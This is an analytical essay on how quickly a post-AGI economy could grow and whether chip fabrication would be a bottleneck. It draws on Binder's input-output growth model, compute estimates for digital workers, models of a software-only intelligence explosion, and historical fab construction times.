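Coleman starts from today's chip industry and asks how much AGI would speed it up. In his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), starts instead from the whole economy. He finds that if machines did all the work and nearly everything they made went into making more machines, output could double roughly every year with the methods US industry used in 2017, even after allowing for construction delays.

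Today's economy reinvests little in growth. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be useless without extra workers, but he argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot, so AGI would let the economy manufacture its workers too. Chipmaking seems to face the same labor limit. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, found that a shortage of skilled people restricts how far chip manufacturing can expand over the next decade.

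### How fast an economy could copy itself

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The figures for aluminium smelting, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder uses the 2017 US tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors.

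From these he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. In simplified notation, the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of every sector's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. A gives the inputs each sector uses up per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and K gives the capital each sector needs. The equation requires total output to cover the inputs, the replacements and the new capital for growth. One mix of sectors lets them all grow together at the maximum rate.

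Suppose, for simplicity, that the economy has a single sector, in which a dollar of yearly output requires a dollar of capital, uses up 50 cents of inputs and causes 10 cents of wear. That leaves 40 cents to add to each dollar of capital, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. Growth compounds continuously in this model, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or about 1.7 years.

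Binder first treats labour as free, then adds the robots and computers that would replace it. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. His central estimate is that one petaflop is enough to match a human brain, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. On that estimate, one server with eight H100 chips could replace about 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost about $425,000. Each sector has to buy robots and computing in proportion to its wage bill.

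These are the resulting doubling times, in years, before any construction delays:

| How intensively factories run | Free labour | Central cost of robots and computing | Tenfold cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

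If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, the economy still doubles in about two years at current operating hours. These increases have little effect because robots and computing are a small part of what this economy makes. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction and machinery together account for 37%, compared with 6% today.

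### What waiting costs

Lead times slow the growth of an economy that builds its own factories, because it can order more factories only once earlier ones start producing. Steel tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing until the factory opens. In an economy growing at 80% a year, compounded continuously, capital put to use immediately would multiply almost fivefold in the two years a factory might take to build.

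Binder accounts for this by multiplying the capital each sector needs by e^(gL), where L is the lag between committing the capital and using it. He doesn't know g in advance, so he guesses a value, inflates the capital requirements, recalculates the growth rate and repeats until the two rates agree. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a version with one sector, which amounts to

g = g₀ × e^(−gL)

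where g₀ is the growth rate without a lag. With factories running around the clock, g₀ is 0.79. A half-year lag on all capital reduces g to about 0.59, very close to the 0.58 that Binder gets from the full tables. His table gives yearly growth rates for different lags, again with factories running around the clock and the central cost of replacing labour:

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
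| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

These are effective lags, which Binder puts at about half the construction time. In a six-month project, the first materials are tied up for six months and the last for almost no time, so the average lag is three months. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut that to three to six months.

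For his main estimate, he assumes effective lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and allows for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. The economy then doubles in 1.2 years if factories run around the clock with normal downtime, or in nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years under a standard economic model of saving.

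The half-the-build-time rule underestimates the lag for a fab. It applies while builders are still adding capital, but a fab also has to qualify its process and raise its yield after many of its machines are installed. Suppose construction takes two years and reaching full output takes one more. Capital waits an average of one year during construction, then through most of the following year. The effective lag is close to two years, whereas applying the rule to all three years would give one and a half.

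Even so, a two-year lag on all the economy's capital wouldn't prevent fast growth. In the one-sector formula, the lag reduces g from 0.79 to 0.37, so the economy doubles in just under two years. It can double in less time than a factory takes to build because it keeps starting larger batches of factories while earlier ones are under construction.

### Getting there from today's economy

The current US economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines and metals, to grow this fast straight away. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition using an imaginary planner who decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and where to invest, while keeping consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start from a small base. Utilities are the slowest of the important sectors, so Binder uses their output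 as a rough measure of the size of the economy.

| Assumptions, with factories running around the clock | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lag, present consumption held constant | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Half-year lag, up to 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| One-year lag, up to 50% invested | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| One-year lag, up to 30% invested | 6.7 | More than 10 |

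Binder and Coleman may disagree less about the first few years than their conclusions suggest. Under Binder's more realistic assumptions, the economy doesn't double within the two to three years that Coleman's estimate covers. Most of the fast growth comes later. The robot population passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight.

Binder's transition model assumes that automation works from the start and that investment goes where the planner sends it. Real investors might hesitate, and builders might need time to learn to use robots. But he also expects the economy to have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but revealed very little about how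 likely it was. That seems fair, since a maximum growth rate doesn't predict actual growth.

### How growth might accelerate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, gets a similar starting speed from rougher calculations. They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, using cameras and microphones to give each of them advice and coordinate large projects.
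2. Robots replace the workers, and networks of automated factories make more robots and factories.
3. Very small machines build things at close to the limits set by physics.

The first stage could begin before robots are good enough to replace people. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual performance would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work would double it again. Together these gains multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten. After this one-time increase, the limits of human labour stop further progress.

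They estimate that the number of robots would initially double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of their methods uses the ratio of manufacturers' physical capital to the value they add each year, which was about two in the US in 2022. At that rate, it would take about two years to pay for a second set of capital. They think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster.

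The other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But that price depends on the maker being able to spread the cost of the factory over many years, and a robot population that doubles in a few months would need new factories almost immediately. For this reason, Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human thinking that goes into making robots.

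Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, as experience makes robots cheaper to produce. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three would take three years and the next three 18 months, so the robot population would grow 64-fold in four and a half years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, by analogy with rats and fruit flies. The analogy is weak evidence about chips, because these animals can reproduce without building anything like an EUV machine.

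Binder also expects growth to be faster than his first estimate. He calculates a doubling time of four to eight months if production methods change but rely only on existing or historical technology. An automated economy wouldn't need offices, for example, and could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It could also bring back older methods that need more labour and less capital. A 1947 steel mill employing 50 workers might suit it better than a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery.

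Old methods can't help much with making chips. No 1947 factory could make an AI processor, and in Binder's calculation all the robots and computing come from 2017 methods. These changes might speed up much of the economy more than they speed up chip production. Long lags also reduce the benefit of more productive capital. In the one-sector formula with a two-year lag, doubling g₀ from 0.79 to 1.58 raises the actual growth rate by only 44%.

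### Would chips hold everything back?

A commenter on Part 1 thought that leading-edge chip production might be the main bottleneck to doubling the world's physical capital, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult. The commenter still considered this unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up too small a share of the required capital to be the bottleneck, and that the economy could make up for longer lead times by expanding the sector more. In a follow-up comment, one reader questioned whether extra spending could do this in such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at first. Another commenter wondered whether EUV lithography would be hard to expand while mature nodes could grow much more easily.

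Under the lag formula, Binder's reply requires the economy to hold more of its capital in fabs. Suppose chip capacity has to grow at 0.59 a year, his main estimate with factories running around the clock, and fabs have an effective lag of two years. The lag multiplies the capital tied up in fabs by e^(0.59 × 2), or about 3.3. Fabs that would otherwise be 2% of the economy's capital would be about 6%, which an economy reinvesting most of its output could afford.

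Current spending supports this part of the argument. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean, of the AI 2027 compute forecast, describe a "fab CapEx overhang", meaning that chip revenue could support much more capital spending on fabs. TSMC had invested about $150 billion over five years, including the full cost of building its 5 nm and 3 nm nodes. If that investment depreciates over five years, the fifth of TSMC's capacity that Nvidia was using cost about $6 billion a year. They expected Nvidia to earn about $200 billion in revenue from that capacity in 2025. Making that share of the fabs ten times as expensive would add $54 billion a year, only about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue.

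Yet there is a chip shortage. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* blames TSMC's investment decisions. The company's capital spending jumped in 2021 but fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT was driving up demand for data centres. The think tank CNAS (2026) attributes chipmakers' caution to long lead times, high capital costs and the industry's history of booms and busts. This partly supports Binder's case, because much of the shortage came from decisions that AGI could change. If customers paid in advance and demand looked certain, chipmakers would have less reason to be cautious. As in the car chip shortage, though, extra spending would not raise output until new fabs and machines were ready.

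The input-output tables are poorly suited to showing how quickly those machines could arrive. Each of the 398 sectors is assigned the average capital needs of one of about 70 broader groups, so a chip fab is assumed to need as much capital per dollar of output as the average for its group. Part 2 uses only 71 sectors for everything. Machinery is one of them, so the model assumes that spare capacity for making tractors can make lithography machines equally well, although a real tractor factory can't produce EUV optics. This is part of why machinery can double within months in the model.

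Binder's test of tenfold costs shows that expensive chips wouldn't slow the economy much, but a high price doesn't guarantee that suppliers can deliver. The tables also describe US production in 2017, three years before TSMC launched its 5 nm node. Binder assumes that all growth beyond existing trade comes from domestic factories, so the US would have to reproduce a supply chain that, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* notes, also runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Binder acknowledged in his reply that a chip bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector, and said he hadn't investigated this in detail.

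Part 3 deals with some of this. Binder gives each sector its own construction lag and adds commissioning time for chip fabs, where he assumes AI can shorten yield learning but not eliminate it. He gets growth of 0.68 a year, slightly higher than the 0.63 he gets by applying one lag to all structures and another to all equipment. But he leaves out order backlogs, because waiting in a queue isn't part of the time it takes to build something. By that rule, most of the 12 to 18 months that Coleman gives for an EUV order wouldn't count. This makes sense for long-run growth if the supplier can keep expanding, but a long queue is also a sign that supply isn't keeping up with orders.

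His evidence for short construction times comes from ordinary factories too, mainly Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. That shows a large industrial building can go up quickly, but a fab also needs a cleanroom and far more delicate machinery, so its builders may find it much harder to save the same proportion of time.

The physical economy could keep doubling for years while computing power grew much more slowly, provided that each robot needs little computing power. By Binder's figures, one H100 could control almost four robots, so 20 million robots would need only about 5 million H100s. The 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean forecast for the end of 2027 could control about 375 million robots if they did nothing else, which is roughly the number of robots Binder expects around year eight. But at the high end of Binder's range for the human brain's computing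 power, each robot would need 100 times as much computing, and the same chips could control fewer than 4 million. A shortage of chips would then hold back the robots almost from the start.

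## The view that existing chips and better software are enough

A shortage of new fabs matters much less if each existing chip can do more work. Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner both estimated that the chips a company would own before AGI arrived could run hundreds of millions of human-equivalents, or nearly that many. If better software then multiplied what those chips could do, digital populations and AI research could grow very quickly with little change to the factories.

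### Digital workers on 100 million chips

Binder's figure of one petaflop for a human brain traces back to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy that drew on talks with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith tried four methods and gave most weight to estimating the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. Using that method, he found a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible. He thought 10^15, or one petaflop, was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These estimates assume the right software, which he warned could be very hard to create.

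Dean forecasts a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the whole stock could perform 10^23 a second. Chips can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so one copy of an AGI running nonstop would work as many hours as 4.4 employees.

| Operations a second per brain | Copies running at once, chips at full speed | Equivalent full-time workers | Equivalent workers with chips at 10% of full speed |
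| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 10 billion | 44 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 10^15 | 100 million | 440 million | 44 million |
| 10^17 | 1 million | 4.4 million | 440,000 |

The last column is more realistic, since Epoch AI assumed that chips running AI models achieve only 5–30% of their rated speed. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double every figure in the table. But companies also need chips for training and experiments, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 44% of its computing power to run models. At that share, the central case falls from 44 million workers to about 19 million.

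The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 10,000. Doubling the number of chips every year for thirteen years would change the population by less than that.

### What agents use in practice

Working AI systems are a better guide than brains to how much computing a task needs, at least for the tasks they can already do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, and that each token took 100 billion to 600 billion operations. Spread over the hour, that is 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second, which is below Carlsmith's central figure.

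This is one reason why Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, while dividing the same computing power by one petaflop per brain gives only about 100,000. Part of the gap arises because the 100,000 work around the clock and the 7 million work eight-hour days. If both worked eight-hour days, the gap would shrink from 70-fold to about 20-fold.

A different problem with agents in 2026 is that they read far more than they write. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for human users. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text they had already processed. Because agents read so much, SemiAnalysis replaced the single requests of about 8,000 tokens in its hardware benchmark with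 traffic from coding agents.

A KV cache saves the results of a model's earlier reading, which avoids repeating the arithmetic but fills up memory. Dean considers a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 5 terabytes. Setting some memory aside for other uses leaves 11 terabytes for caches, enough for 440 copies of the model with an average of 20,000 tokens of context each. To produce one more token for every copy, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes of model and caches. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second, about five times Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed.

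Those 440 copies come to 4.4 per H100-equivalent. But each copy's cache grows with the length of its context, and 20,000 tokens is short for an agent that has to keep track of a large project. With 200,000 tokens each, only 44 copies would fit, fewer than one for every two H100-equivalents, and they would run no faster.

Running copies faster also means running fewer of them. On 1,000 of these chips, Dean could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster option produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, so a population that is both huge and very fast would need far more hardware than one that is only huge or only very fast.

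An estimate based on memory supply is surprisingly close to Carlsmith's central estimate. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, the range Li and Bye used to calculate working hours. If those chips amount to roughly Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents, each agent needs 0.6 to 3 H100-equivalents. The agreement is partly luck, because one estimate is based on arithmetic and the other on memory, and today's agents can't replace a whole worker.

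Software can change these numbers quickly. By Li and Bye's figure of 1.9 billion, switching to DeepSeek V4 Pro would let the same chips run 11 to 58 times as many agents, though less capable ones. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because hardware got cheaper. Still, if software alone let AGI run on a tenth of the computing power, 100 million digital workers could become a billion without new fabs.

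### Can software improve itself on a fixed stock of chips?

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms. These let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which find further improvements, and each round goes faster than the last.

The usual objection is that research also needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. A million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but no free chips to test them on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this disagreement into an equation:

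yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for research and L is the research labour, human or artificial. θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. F combines computing power and labour into a single measure of research effort, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well one can replace the other.

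Suppose computing power and labour count equally and both start at 1. Then labour rises 100-fold while computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort after the rise | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | φ > 1 |
| 1 | 10 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on computing power |
| 2 | 30 | φ + λ > 1 |

With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the research effort, so an explosion would require φ above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion. With σ above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which is much easier to meet. They cite earlier work that found this possible, though the evidence is mixed.

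### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee, and the size of the response gives σ.

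The first model uses raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, which makes a software-only explosion look possible. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current AI models. It gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two models disagree because raw computing power got much cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. The best AI systems grew so fast that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. In both models, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing rather than people. This suggests that computing was replacing people if its price was falling relative to wages, but that companies couldn't do without it if its relative price was rising.

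The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research computing power, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, even though it is one of the things they built the model to study. It also puts training computing power on both sides of the regression, so σ depends entirely on how headcount moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

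The first estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of computing power. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike the other two estimates, is below the dividing line of 1 in the paper's own theory. Given 27 observations and so much guesswork in the inputs, I don't think the paper is strong evidence either way. It is more useful for showing what the answer depends on.

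This view depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they could reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many. A fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at it could keep easing the limit on computing power. Companies could also get more computing power without waiting for new fabs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so taking over the rest would give them a one-time increase to three to five times as much.

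Labour may also be a limit. Phil Trammell, also at Epoch AI, argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back millions of automated researchers. This would mean a low λ in the equation.

Dean accepts that experiments will be a growing bottleneck. In his forecast, the leading company raises the share of its computing power used for experiments from 14% in early 2027 to 35% at the end of the year. It keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6%, because additional researchers would have too little computing power to work with. Computing power for experiments grows about fivefold over the year, while the speed-up in AI research grows 500-fold, from 4 times the normal pace to 2,000 times. The scenario therefore still relies heavily on better and more plentiful researchers to make up for scarce experiments.

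### When software runs into the chip supply

If labour can't replace computing power, slow fabs would hold back software too. With abundant AI researchers and σ below 1, research effort in Whitfill and Wu's first model grows only as fast as computing power. For φ below 1, the long-run growth rate of algorithm quality is then

g_A = λ / (1 − φ) × g_K

where g_K is the growth rate of research computing power. Take the case where λ / (1 − φ) equals 1, so algorithms improve exactly as fast as computing power grows. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for new chips, hardware and software together would improve 6.25-fold a year. If hardware growth fell to 1.54-fold, the rate implied by normal growth in wafer capacity and chip efficiency, the combined figure would fall to about 2.4-fold.

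Chips could also limit progress later, when a company has designed a more capable AI but can't run it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with "physical headroom", which is the computing power available when software alone would allow AGI, divided by the computing power that AGI needs. A headroom of 2 means that twice the necessary computing power is available.

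Burtsev assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, after allowing for better algorithms. He also assumes computing power grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% a year with compounding. In his test scenario, improvements in AI research feed back into further improvements only slightly faster than research gets harder, and software takes 11.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence. The last column below follows from his assumptions.

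| Physical headroom | Effect of the hardware limit | Years from the software date for AGI until there is enough computing power for superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | None; hardware stays ahead of software | 10.1 |
| 2 | Delays superintelligence but not AGI | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | Delays both | 19.6 |

Burtsev chose the headroom, the 100-fold requirement and the growth rate to illustrate how the model behaves, and his growth rate is far below the present trend. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and the headroom were 2, the wait would be only 4.3 years, and hardware would stay well ahead of the slow software progress in this scenario.

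Faster software progress makes the hardware limit more important. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to superintelligence in about five months. Even if the present trend in chips continues, a headroom of 2 would stretch that to the same 4.3 years. Anyone who expects such a fast transition must therefore assume either that there will be a lot of spare computing power when AGI arrives or that superintelligence needs little more computing power than AGI does.

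Better software can make up for slow chip production in some scenarios, depending on what is supposed to grow. Whitfill and Wu define "effective compute" as algorithm quality multiplied by physical computing power. Software alone could raise that tenfold, and could do the same for the number of digital workers or what they can do. But if a scenario has the physical stock of chips doubling every year for a decade, better AI models don't reduce the number of chips that fabs have to deliver.

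## How long a fab takes to build and what automated construction could shorten

### Construction times since 1990

Companies around the world built about 635 fabs from scratch between 1990 and 2020. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, calculated that they took an average of 682 days, or just under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production. The average excludes time spent on permits and earlier planning.

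| Region | Average time, 1990–2020 (days) | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

A figure of 28 to 32 months for East Asia would therefore be too long for construction alone. It would fit these averages only if it also included 5 to 13 months of planning before construction or production ramp-up after it.

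Size made little difference to construction time. The 32 fabs in China that could each process at least 100,000 wafers a month took 655 days on average, less than the 701 days for all fabs there. Taiwan's few fabs of that size took 731 days, about 12% longer than its overall average. Builders presumably put more crews to work at once on a large site. Experience may have helped too, since foreign companies such as Samsung and SK hynix run many of the most advanced fabs in China.

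The American record suggests that much of the time it takes to build a fab isn't due to physical limits. Fabs in the United States took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642 days over the same period, so more complicated chips can't explain much of the American increase. In the 2010s, American fabs took 43% longer than Taiwanese ones, even without counting permits, although the American average covers only 22 fabs.

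More recent estimates are similar or slightly longer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* cites Deloitte's estimate of two to three years from groundbreaking to the first chips. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, also gave two to three years to build a fab, plus one to two years to ramp up production. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave five to seven years for A14, the company's next full generation after 2 nm, but that includes inventing the process, which a company can skip if it copies a fab it already knows how to run.

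A large fab in Taiwan owned by an unnamed American company took only about 19 months to build, according to an executive at Exyte, a company that builds fabs (TrendForce, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte puts a similar fab in the United States at 38 months, partly because American crews don't build around the clock. The 38 months include permits. Permits and grid connections can add years to a project, but neither is a physical limit on how fast a fab can be built.

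An announcement is a poor guide to when work on a fab started, which may be why TSMC's latest schedules look even faster. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, only about 15 to 20 months later, as Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. In April, it had announced a different 3 nm fab in Tainan for the first half of 2027, which would be far too soon if construction hadn't already been well under way.

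### What each stage has to wait for

A typical Taiwanese fab of the 2010s took about 21 months. By Coleman's figures, installing an EUV machine takes three or four months, and processing the first wafers takes another three or four. That leaves roughly 13 to 15 months for everything before the machines go in.

| Stage | Rough duration | What it waits for | What mainly limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
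| Groundwork and foundations | Part of the first 13 to 15 months | The site and the design | Labour; concrete curing |
| Structure | Part of the first 13 to 15 months | Foundations strong enough to carry it | Labour; concrete curing |
| Cleanroom | Part of the first 13 to 15 months | A closed shell | Specialised labour |
| Utilities | Part of the first 13 to 15 months | Space in the structure; overlaps with the cleanroom | Specialised labour; equipment deliveries |
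| Machine installation | 3 to 4 months for an EUV machine | Clean air, power and the machines themselves | Machine deliveries |
| Qualification | At least 3 to 4 months | A complete set of machines | The time a wafer takes to pass through |

The time concrete takes to harden is the clearest physical limit in the first four stages, but it probably accounts for a few months at most, because crews can work on one section while another hardens. Most of the remaining time is spent on work that more people, or better organised people, could do faster.

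Utilities may be the hardest part of the building to speed up with ordinary labour. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day (VerWey) and needs pipework that keeps water, gases and chemicals extremely pure. The construction company Clark Pacific blames delays on a shortage of workers who know these systems and on equipment with long delivery times (O'Brien, *Building at High Speeds*). AGI could remove the first problem by giving robots the missing skills, but pumps and purifiers would still have to be made and delivered.

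Some stages can't overlap completely, even with unlimited labour. Chipmaking machines are very sensitive to vibration, so heavy construction near running machines could spoil their output. This might also limit how quickly an automated company could extend a fab while using it.

Installing the machines takes longer than the table suggests, because a fab has hundreds of them and they don't all arrive together. TrendForce reported in early 2026, for example, that the building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete, but machines were still being installed that October. TSMC now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, well over a year after the building was finished. It is taking this long even though TSMC had already opened a fab on the same site, which began commercial production in late 2024, according to Focus Taiwan.

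### What robot crews and prefabrication could save

Exyte's explanation for slow American construction implies that Taiwanese crews already work around the clock. Robots could save a lot of time in the United States just by working nights, but in Taiwan they would have to work faster than people or do more tasks at once. Here is what that would do to the 21-month Taiwanese fab:

| Work before the machines go in | Time from groundbreaking to first production |
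| --- | --- |
| 13 to 15 months, as in the 2010s | 21 months |
| Twice as fast | About 14 months |
| Three to six months, Binder's guess for robot crews | 9 to 14 months |
| Already finished when the order comes | 6 to 8 months |

These totals include only one EUV installation and one pass of wafers, so they are close to the physical minimum with today's machines and processes. A real fab would take longer, as the Arizona case shows.

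They also assume that the machines are ready when the cleanroom is. An EUV machine now takes a year or more to arrive, so a company that ordered its machines on the day it broke ground would gain almost nothing from finishing the building in three months. TSMC avoids this delay by planning with its suppliers well in advance. To benefit from faster construction after AGI, a company would have to order machines before it started building, or its suppliers would have to deliver them faster.

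Prefabrication would save time even without robots. A factory can cast columns and floor panels while crews are still digging the foundations, so the concrete in those parts hardens before it reaches the site. O'Brien describes this as replacing sequential work on site with parallel assembly. Clark Pacific has an interest in the argument because it sells prefabricated buildings, but the logic is sound. Prefabrication would also suit early robots, because working in a factory would probably be easier for them than working on a crowded building site.

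AI could help coordinate construction before capable robots exist. A manager at the engineering company Bechtel told Semiconductor Engineering that the firms on these projects tend to "throw things over the fence at each other". Coleman's estimate that better planning would save three to six months seems plausible for an American fab, given how much longer the average one takes to build than in the 1990s, but a builder that already finishes in 19 months has less to gain.

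Suppose automation cuts the build time from 21 months to 14. If orders for new capacity double each year, finishing seven months sooner means about 50% more capacity arrives in any given year. To raise the growth rate as well, companies would have to increase the number of fabs they start each year more quickly. Robots might matter most here, because a country has a limited number of cleanroom fitters, and a factory could make more robots to do that work.

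### Building cleanrooms ahead of demand

A company could also build cleanrooms before it has orders to fill them. The empty building accounts for only 20–40% of the cost of a new fab, according to VerWey, and the machines make up most of the rest. A chipmaker spending $60 billion a year on new fabs could therefore build an extra year's worth of cleanrooms for $12 billion to $24 billion. TSMC could afford that, since it held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026.

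TSMC has moved a little in this direction. In April, an analyst asked Wei whether the company would build cleanroom space first, since a lack of it seemed to be slowing expansion. Wei said TSMC was bringing forward both cleanroom construction and machine purchases, but he didn't commit to building cleanrooms that might stand empty.

Spare cleanrooms would be most useful in the first year or two after AGI. Chipmakers could respond to a sudden jump in demand without waiting for new buildings, as long as they could get the machines. But if demand kept doubling every year, they would soon fill a year's worth of spare cleanrooms, and growth would again depend on how many new buildings the industry could start.

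### How much the AI boom has already sped things up

The AI boom shows on a small scale what happens when chipmakers suddenly want much more capacity. TSMC used to build or convert about four fab phases a year on average (a phase is a section of a fab complex that the company builds and equips as a unit). In 2025 and 2026 it has been doing nine a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. The nine for 2026 include packaging plants as well as wafer fabs, so they don't all add wafer capacity.

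TSMC spent $101 billion on new plant and equipment over the three years to 2025 and has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, roughly 1.8 times the annual average for those years. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that by July 2026, the company's forecast of the equipment it would need that year had risen to 1.9 times its forecast at the end of 2025. Jeffrey Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, said the company's suppliers were unprepared for this increase. By October, TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction.

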